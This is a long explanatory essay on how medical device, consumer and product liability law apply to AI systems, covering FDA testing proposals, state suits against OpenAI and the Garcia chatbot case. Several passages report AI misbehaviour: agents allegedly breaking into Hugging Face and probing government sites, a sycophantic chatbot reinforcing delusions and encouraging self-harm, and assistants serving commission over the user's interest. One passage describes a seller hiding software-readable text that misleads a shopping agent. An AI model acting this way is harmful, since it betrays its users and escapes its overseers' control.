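Nobody can test a language model on every question a patient might type. Medical schools can't test a trainee on every case she will meet either, so they examine a sample of her knowledge and then supervise her with patients. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment that follows the same pattern.

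The first part is benchmarking, which means running the finished product through large sets of standard test cases before any patient uses it. The FDA proposes ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, staying within the product's purpose when a user tries to take it further, and calculating doses by weight. Testers would also repeat and reword questions to see whether the answers change, and compare results across groups of patients. For agents, they would check whether the system detects tool failures and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

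The second part is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods, from the least to the most demanding:

- running the product on real patients' past data;
- "shadow deployment", in which the product works alongside live care but clinicians don't see its output;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- review of real cases by independent clinicians;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

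Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and not every product would need a prospective study. A second language model could do some of the grading if it were independent of both the company and the developer.

Comparing language models with doctors is useful, but an examination is weaker evidence of a model's overall ability. A trainee who passes a hard examination on drug doses can almost certainly tell a toddler from an adult, so examiners can infer a good deal from a sample of questions. Language models have much less even abilities, and a model that passes the same examination may still fail an easy question in unusual wording. The tests with repeated and reworded questions partly address this, so they deserve more weight for software than for a person.

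### Less proof before sale, more checking after

In its most consequential suggestion, the FDA is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a product is in use, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). To monitor it, the company might repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance.

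Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has argued for this trade since 2024 and calls it the paper's most important idea. A study before sale tests one version of the product on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

A rough calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose a product gives a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 answers. A test of 3,000 cases before sale has about a 74% chance of finding no such error (0.9999^3,000). If patients then ask a million questions a year, about 100 of them will get a dangerous answer. Clinicians who review a random 1% of the answers will find one on average, with about a 37% chance of finding none. Monitoring can reveal errors that the first test missed, but relying on it makes more sense for advice about poison ivy than about insulin, because patients are exposed to the errors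 first and a small random sample may miss them too.

Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, doubts that the FDA will accept later data in place of earlier proof. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, she says the agency has offered to do so before but has been reluctant in practice.

It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening". *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. These groups have an interest in avoiding blame, but they are right that a clinic can't inspect the model it uses. *How should the FDA regulate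 generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments on the paper.

### What score should count as a pass?

Lenz makes a more basic objection. The maker of an ordinary device first writes down what the product must do, for example that a thermometer must be accurate to within 0.1 degrees, and that requirement determines the pass mark for testing. The FDA describes many ways to test a generative device, but Lenz finds no discussion of how a company should write the requirements. She thinks that question should come before the choice of tests.

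For answers that have no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". That helps, but it does not settle which mistakes matter. A product that matches the median doctor on average could make fewer small errors and more fatal ones. Another product could be worse than a doctor but better than what a parent would otherwise have at two in the morning. Someone has to choose the comparison and the acceptable rate of serious errors before any product can pass or fail a test, and banks have the same problem when they grade an agent's letters.

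### Confidential files and questions about agents

Many medical products will run on a model that the device company rents and can't inspect. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on a model, including its design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's promises to announce updates. Device companies could, with permission, refer to the file without seeing it. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the way a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug company that buys them.

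Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not mean the model was approved for any use, and that the device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make the files useful. A developer that earns little from medical customers may decide not to submit one.

The FDA mostly asks questions about agents, including whether they need extra tests or oversight because they plan over many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Some health care agents, such as one that only books appointments, would not be medical devices.

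### Does the FDA have the power?

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not address whether its ideas fit within existing law. Lenz thinks the proposed testing before sale mostly fits, but that some of the proposed monitoring may need new powers. The 2025 ruling on laboratory tests gives the agency good reason to be careful about how far it stretches the statute.

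*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the FDA's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. Both can be partly right, because the statute clearly covers a generative product sold to diagnose disease, but the tests the FDA has used for fixed software would provide little evidence about whether such a product is safe.

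### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that include some AI. After the August paper came out, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. But in June 2026, according to McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models.

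UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum, the blood sugar target and the formula for changing the dose. The patient tells the app her readings by voice or text, and it replies with the next dose. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

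The FDA cleared it in December 2025 through the 510(k) route, as substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator. According to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the agency relied on software documents and usability studies. The summary lists no clinical studies and does not mention a language model.

The two accounts probably depend on a definition. In 2024 the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" to mean a device in which generative AI is "integral" to its output or function. If the model only collects readings for a fixed calculator, the FDA may not count it as integral. This distinction is sensible but imperfect, because a model that only collects readings can still cause harm. If it transcribes a spoken blood sugar reading of 80 as 180, the calculator will compute a dose from the wrong number. Limiting how much each dose can change would reduce the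 harm but not eliminate it.

Other generative products are reaching patients or getting closer to the market. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not authorisation, to a few of them, including tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. It has also admitted generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from needing authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

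### Approving changes in advance

A device company normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes it can describe beforehand, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what it may alter, how it will test each alteration and what result counts as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. As the FDA (2025) explained in UpDoc's clearance letter, a change that follows the plan needs no new submission. Making any other significant change without a new submission breaks the law.

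Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. The agency first tried the idea under its existing powers, and legislation later gave it a firmer legal basis.

These plans could suit language models well because a developer can update a model at any time. Suppose a device company's supplier replaces the model on a Friday. The company might be unable to keep the old version running during a full FDA review, which could take months. Under a plan that set the tests in advance, it could rerun the original benchmarks over the weekend and switch the product off if any result fell below the agreed threshold. The company would not have to predict what the supplier will change.

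But the company first has to know about the change. It can negotiate for advance notice and the right to stay on an old version, or repeat a set of test questions every night to catch an unannounced update, as Innolitics proposed in 2024. UpDoc's much narrower plan allows six kinds of change, such as new insulin products, languages and ways of entering data, but does not allow replacing the language model. Every change must leave the dose calculation deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose, which a company could not promise if its language model chose the dose.

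### Europe and Britain

Whether software counts as a device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the purpose that the maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising. General-purpose software is not a device even when a hospital uses it, so the household assistant probably wouldn't count as one in Europe either.

EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for clinicians' software. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a French case about prescribing software, that a function which uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device. Under the current regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls at least in class IIa, which requires an independent body to assess the maker's compliance. It goes into the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible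 harm. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some of these products. A dose calculator that an American company can sell to clinics without FDA review may therefore need an independent assessment in Germany.

British law is based on an older EU directive and puts much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own compliance. But Britain is stricter than the United States about some of what counts as a device. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write notes, are likely to be medical devices if they summarise with generative AI. The British regulator, the MHRA, also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on real products to find out where the existing rules fail.

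### When software practises medicine

Device law governs products, while American states decide who may practise medicine. A state license allows a doctor to diagnose and prescribe, and a medical board can revoke it. An AI agent that renews a prescription by itself could fall under both sets of rules, and FDA clearance would not settle whether state law allows it to prescribe.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah became the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. Doctronic, the company behind the chatbot, works under a state programme that waives rules for approved experiments. At launch, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acted alone. Even if they found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%. Renewals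 are a sensible place to begin because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but the patient may have since developed a new condition or started another medicine.

Utah's medical board wants the pilot stopped. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah granted waivers and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A state can't waive a federal statute, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene. Utah has nevertheless expanded the experiment. By October it included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

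Other states have restricted the use of AI in health care. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, although licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. California forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health care license. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the product.

If a state licensed software to prescribe, it would need a substitute for suspension, the medical board's main sanction. Suspending a doctor affects that doctor's patients, but suspending a prescribing agent would cut off all its patients at once, so the state would need another way to renew their prescriptions.

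## Does consumer law cover a company's agent and a consumer's own?

Consumer law applies to almost any business that deals with the public, with no threshold like device law's intended use. The household assistant's deployer therefore has duties to the parent even if device law never applies. A shop that puts an agent on its website to answer customers has the same duties.

### What makes a practice deceptive or unfair

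In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury if enough people suffer them.

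Suppose a shop's agent falsely tells a customer that she can't return a faulty pushchair. A reasonable customer would believe it, and it costs her money. Consumer law applies equally whether the statement came from a clerk, a web page or a language model. The test is the likely effect on the customer and, unlike the test in American spoofing law, doesn't require intent. An agent can also be unfair without making a false statement, for instance by asking a customer 20 questions before it will cancel her subscription.

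The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 use a similar test for misleading practices. A misleading practice is illegal if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying or cancelling, that she would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant. If a practice is likely to affect a vulnerable group in particular, a court considers the average member of that group instead. Both laws also ban aggressive selling and a list of specific practices.

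These tests work better for an advertisement that thousands of people see than for a conversation that only one person sees. A regulator who suspects an agent of pressuring lonely customers has to collect many chats to tell whether it does so regularly. That makes the practice harder to prove, but the rule doesn't have to be reinterpreted.

Penalties differ between the US and Britain much more than the legal tests do. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main method of recovering customers' money. Since April 2025, Britain's CMA has been able to rule on breaches and impose fines without going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that, in the CMA's view, these powers apply to an agent's conduct exactly as they do to a person's.

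### Air Canada's chatbot

On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied within the 90 days. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

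Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the claim as one for the tort of negligent misrepresentation. The claim required proof that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave wrong information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

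Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to think one part of the site less reliable than another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

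The result is clearly right, but the decision is weak authority for harder cases. It doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada supplied no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The conversation was nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the software was probably much simpler than a modern agent. Rivers also didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. If an airline had tested its agent thoroughly and it still gave one customer a wrong answer, the airline would have a better defence in negligence. The FTC could call the same answer deceptive without proving that the airline had been careless.

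### Is an agent like an employee?

The CMA's comparison of an agent to an employee works well for deciding who is responsible, but less well for the same guidance's practical advice to "train" the agent and keep a human checking it.

A shop that rents a general-purpose model usually can't retrain it, but the CMA uses the word loosely, and the shop can do most of what the CMA recommends. It can choose which data the agent uses, write its instructions, test it before launch, and refine "prompts or workflows" when something goes wrong. If a supplier provides the agent, the shop must check that the supplier has taken appropriate steps.

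Instructing an agent is still less reliable than training a clerk. A competent clerk will apply an extended returns policy the day after a manager explains it, and will probably ask about an odd case. Rewording an agent's prompt may correct its answers about returns but change its answers about warranties, and the developer's next update may bring the original mistake back. The shop therefore has to repeat its tests after every change. As with credit decisions, it is safer to have ordinary software calculate the return deadline and let the agent only explain it.

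The advice about human checking is harder to follow literally. If an agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 667 hours a day, or about 83 people on eight-hour shifts. Few shops would use an agent if they needed that many people to check its work. The CMA asks for a "human in the loop", but its worked examples describe regular review, which would put the person on the loop, overseeing the agent without checking every conversation.

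Regular review works better for agents than the employee comparison suggests. If a shop's agent ignores the extended returns policy in 1% of its conversations, a reviewer who reads 200 conversations chosen at random has about an 87% chance of seeing the mistake (1 − 0.99^200). About 200 customers will have received a wrong answer that day, but one correction can fix the problem for later customers, whereas a manager who finds a similar misunderstanding among 50 clerks has to retrain each of them. Review is much less useful against mistakes that are rare or that a customer can't undo.

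### The FTC and false claims about AI

American regulators have mostly pursued companies for claims they made about AI, not for statements their agents made to customers. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

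The FTC continued to bring cases over claims about AI products after the change of administration in 2025. Workado had advertised its tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing. The agency also sued Air AI over promises that its conversational software could replace a customer's sales staff.

Companies have long needed a reasonable basis for factual claims in advertisements. For agents, this rule works as an indirect duty to test. If a company advertises that its household assistant "pays your bills without mistakes", it needs evidence that this is true before the advertisement runs. A company that promises nothing specific avoids the duty, much as a company avoids device law by not mentioning medical uses.

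In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing facts the user had never supplied. The FTC treated the feature as an unfair practice and as a means for others to deceive, and it barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the complaint did not identify any review that had deceived a consumer.

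Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, became chairman in January 2025. That December, after a White House plan called for a review of orders that burden AI, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not established a breach of Section 5, because it was not enough that customers might misuse a tool.

The dissenters had a point about evidence, since the unfairness test requires injury to be likely, not just possible. But a tool that makes up a customer's experience is easier to condemn than a general-purpose model that someone could ask to do the same. If the FTC won't act against the narrow tool, it is unlikely to hold a developer responsible when a deployer uses its model to deceive people. Congress didn't change the statute between the two decisions, so a later Commission could change the policy back just as easily.

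### The states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws, and in 2026 they became more ambitious than the FTC. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against the company behind Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within two weeks OpenAI was cooperating with a wider investigation by a coalition of states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

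The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under the deception claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and reliable while knowing it often gave false or dangerous information. The state cites Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and an advertisement about running a 2,000-acre farm, which did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely suggests human qualities.

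In the unfairness claims, the Florida Attorney General objects to the product itself, alleging faults that include inadequate safety testing, weak age checks, and features that encourage compulsive use. In one claim, Florida cites a federal privacy law about children under 13, but only as evidence that the practice is unfair under state law. Another claim is that the product is unconscionable because users must accept its terms or go without. The remaining claims are for negligence, gross negligence, fraud, and public nuisance, plus two for strict liability for a defective product.

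Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Florida Attorney General says tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. The state also argues that users of the free version are consumers because they give the company their data in exchange for the service.

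On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. In the 2023 litigation against Meta, 42 attorneys general took part.

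OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In June it also cited a tool that predicts users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone it can't confidently classify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The company released ChatGPT for Teens in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate that release. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

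Some of the claims are much stronger than others. A statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is specific enough that a court could test it against what OpenAI knew. A statement that safety is central to the company's mission is vaguer, and judges often dismiss such language as sales talk. The argument about the word "I" looks weakest, at least for adults, because a reasonable adult knows that ChatGPT is software, though it is more persuasive for a lonely 12-year-old.

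### Can a consumer statute stop a new model?

Florida has since asked for more than honest advertising. On September 28, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors off ChatGPT in the meantime, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Its evidence included the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and attempted hacks of US government websites. Some of the October suits similarly seek to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026). OpenAI said it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing else close to the July incident.

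Consumer law starts to look stretched here because Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a misled customer. The states argue that OpenAI told consumers it tested its products adequately, and that the break-ins suggest otherwise. If a court agrees, the natural remedy is to require OpenAI either to stop making the claim or to test its products adequately. An order against developing new models would protect people who never used ChatGPT or saw its advertising, and a judge would have to decide which guardrails were good enough without guidance from the statute.

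Consumer suits can change how a product works. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, Fortune reported. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and OpenAI has said it wants industry-wide policies. Florida's lawyers used OpenAI's calls for regulation against it, writing that the company had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

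OpenAI also tried to keep Florida's case away from a state jury. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September.

### Agents that shop for the consumer

SCL's *When AI Acts* argues that consumer law applies in full once an AI system begins dealing with third parties or carrying out transactions. This is straightforward if the agent works for a business. It is less straightforward if the agent works for a shopper, because she isn't trading and the company that supplies the agent may earn money from the shops she buys from.

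The law firm Linklaters calls such agents "custobots". Its *Custobots and consumer law* lists benefits that include comparing more sellers, switching providers and noticing unused subscriptions. The CMA published its research, *Agentic AI and consumers*, on the same day as its guidance. According to the law firm Ashurst, the main example in that research is an agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and buys things, which is similar to the household assistant.

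E-SIGN, the federal statute on electronic contracts, leaves open whether the household assistant's purchase of the overpriced car seat is attributable to the parent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, helps answer this. It lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no human looks at the terms. Its drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. They also foresaw that software might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

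The parent will probably have to pay. She connected the assistant to her account and told it to buy a seat, and the shop could not have known that she wanted the lowest price. The model law does let an individual cancel a mistaken order if the seller's system gave her no chance to correct it. But that rule covers mistakes an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10, and here the mistake came from the parent's own agent.

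British and European consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Legislators created this right for people who couldn't inspect goods before buying them, and it works equally well for people whose agents chose the goods. They don't have to prove what went wrong inside the agent, but they must notice the problem in time and may have to pay for the return. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

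### Must the assistant be loyal?

If the parent hired a person to find a car seat, agency law would require him to put her interests first. He could not secretly take a commission from a shop, and would have to hand it over to her if he did. Software can't owe such a duty because it isn't a legal person. The company that supplies the software might owe one, but it can state in its terms that it does not act as the user's agent, and no court has decided how far such a term protects the supplier of an AI assistant.

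In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a comparable arrangement, in which car dealers found loans for their customers while taking commission from the lenders. The court held that the dealers owed no duty of loyalty, because they were obviously pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won under a consumer credit statute, partly because the commission was 55% of the total charge for his credit and nobody had told him how large it was.

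The company deploying the household assistant looks more like a loyal agent than a car dealer does, because it sells no car seats and charges a subscription for running errands on the parent's behalf. A free assistant that openly earns its money from commission would be closer to the dealer. A court could reasonably reach different results for the two assistants, even if both ran on the same model.

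Without a duty of loyalty, the parent has to rely mainly on disclosure rules. The EU directive bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, and the CMA expects a deal-comparison agent to disclose how it ranks results and how much of the market it has searched. In the United States, the FTC could treat a false claim to have found the "cheapest" seat as deceptive. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* asks what happens if a system puts commercial incentives ahead of the consumer. A disclosure rule would let the deployer keep recommending the more expensive seat as long as it told her that it earns commission, whereas a duty of loyalty would forbid this unless she had agreed to it. Disclosure also helps least when she is using the product so that she doesn't have to read anything.

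British law gives a consumer a further claim about quality, which is stronger if her AI assistant counts as digital content than if it counts as a service. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that she pays for must be of satisfactory quality and match its description, even if the seller took every care. A service only has to be performed with reasonable care and skill. A subscription assistant has features of both, and if a court called it a service, she would have to prove carelessness. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content avoids much of this argument by applying the same conformity rules to digital content and digital services. It also covers many products that consumers get in exchange for personal data.

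Shops may also try to mislead the agent directly. For example, a seller might hide text on its page, readable only by software, calling an overpriced car seat the cheapest on the market. If the parent's agent buys the seat, she loses money even though no human has believed anything false. A court might treat a statement to her agent as a statement to her. The American unfairness test is a simpler route because it requires an injury she couldn't reasonably avoid, but not that anyone was misled.

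### Can a shop refuse to deal with an agent?

A consumer's assistant can't compare prices at shops that block it. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judge thought a customer's permission was probably not enough to let an agent use the site.

Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, and it alleged that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Both points matter because of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company logged in to Facebook accounts with the users' permission. An appeals court held that this permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. Perplexity argues that its agent should have the same access as the customer because it only does what she could do herself.

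Consumer law regulates how a shop treats its customers but generally doesn't give them a right to send software in their place, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Some laws even restrict automated buyers. The US BOTS Act of 2016, for example, bans getting around a ticket seller's purchase limits. Shops have legitimate reasons to want agents to identify themselves, including preventing fraud and protecting customers' accounts. They also have a more self-interested reason, which is that an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product doesn't look at advertisements.

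Amazon offers its own shopping agents, including one that can buy from other retailers' websites. In early 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* describes the wider concern that a few large companies could favour their own agents and exclude rivals. Competition law may be the better tool for that problem, and in Britain the CMA can set conduct rules for very powerful digital platforms it has designated. A court that decides only whose permission counts under a hacking statute can't require a platform to admit agents that identify themselves and behave safely.

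### Four users and their chances of redress

The Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that British law protects users of AI assistants poorly came from a study with the law firm AWO, which MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) dates to December 1, 2025. As Wiggin explains, the study covered conversational products that adapt to the user and take on human-like roles. The lawyers checked data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law, among others, against four invented but realistic cases, which Smakman describes:

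- a wellbeing assistant that seems sympathetic but misses the signs that a user's mental health is getting worse;
- a personal assistant that manages purchases and investments against the user's financial interests;
- a legal advice assistant, linked to a legal centre, that gives a user wrong advice on a housing or benefits claim;
- an AI companion that gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views.

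Some of the reasons for the poor coverage apply well beyond consumer law, such as missing evidence about what the assistant did, an unsettled standard of care, and thresholds like medical purpose. Smakman adds that the law relies on users to notice problems, while the products encourage users to trust them and stop checking. A user who misses a chance to limit her loss may also weaken her own claim, so greater trust in the product may leave her in a worse legal position.

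Some of the harms also don't match anything the law compensates. Consumer law helps the shopping assistant's user most, because the harm comes from transactions and a hidden incentive is a familiar wrong. The legal advice user may have paid nothing and have no contract with the company that built the assistant. A lawyer for the lonely user of the wellbeing product could argue that manipulation kept her using or paying for it, because the European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use an online service as a possible transactional decision. People wouldn't normally call a change in political opinion a transactional decision, so the companion's user probably has no consumer claim unless the company also misled her about the product.

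### Why the CMA is more confident

The CMA says existing consumer law applies to agents, and on October 30, 2026, it joined three other UK regulators in a statement on how existing rules apply to personal agents. For the shopping assistant, the CMA's powers answer much of the objection in the Ada Lovelace study. The CMA can demand documents from a company, examine thousands of transactions and impose a fine, so it doesn't depend on one user noticing a bad purchase and proving how it happened.

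Consumer law helps the other three users less. Causing mental harm or giving wrong advice can breach it, but a fine would not give the legal advice user her benefits back. Gradual political influence mostly falls outside the CMA's remit, however well it enforces the rules. Smakman argues that emotional dependence and manipulation are old risks, but that it is new for a commercial company to be able to cause them in personalised conversations with so many people.

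The CMA's powers over agents also remain largely untried. The first cases it opened under its new powers, in November 2025, were about online pricing and sales tactics such as hidden fees and misleading countdown timers. The CMA can already fine a company whose assistant steers users towards commission-paying shops, and deployers would learn more about the limits from such a fine than from more guidance.

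## Can an AI system be a defective product?

Unlike a fine under consumer law, product liability law can get an injured child's hospital bills paid. It makes manufacturers compensate the people their defective products injure, usually without proof that anyone was careless. American courts have only begun to decide whether it covers language models. The EU has settled part of the question by amending its law, and the new version covers software that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026.

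### What makes a product defective

California's highest court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user in the head. The judges wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the injured people can do little to protect themselves. Most other states followed. A claimant still has to prove that the thing is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

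In the United States, a product is normally a physical object sold commercially, such as a car or a water heater, although judges have sometimes included intangible things such as electricity. Services follow different rules, so a doctor who gives bad advice is liable only if she was careless.

Lawyers recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, as when one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake. A design defect affects every unit because the design is unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they wouldn't otherwise notice.

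Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative the maker could have used. Florida's highest court prefers the consumer-expectations test, while many states require the claimant to show a safer alternative. California allows both tests, and once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

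The household assistant's wrong answer about a feverish child doesn't fit these categories neatly. A carmaker is liable for a cracked brake in one car out of 10,000, however carefully it ran its factory. An assistant that recommends an adult dose for a toddler in one answer out of 10,000 fails just as rarely and randomly, but every copy of the software is identical and matches its design. The parent would therefore probably have to argue that the design itself is defective, which is harder to do.

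### The *Garcia* ruling

The leading American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, and had written in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

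Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling therefore did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Judge Conway began with the general rule that ideas, words and images are not products. Other courts had used this rule to reject claims over a violent video game and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a Lyft driver hit someone. The claimant there said the app had distracted the driver and did not object to any idea it expressed.

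Judge Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the design choices included the characters' human mannerisms, the lack of age checks, and the lack of any way for users to report problems or exclude indecent material. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that the conversations may have done the harm, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

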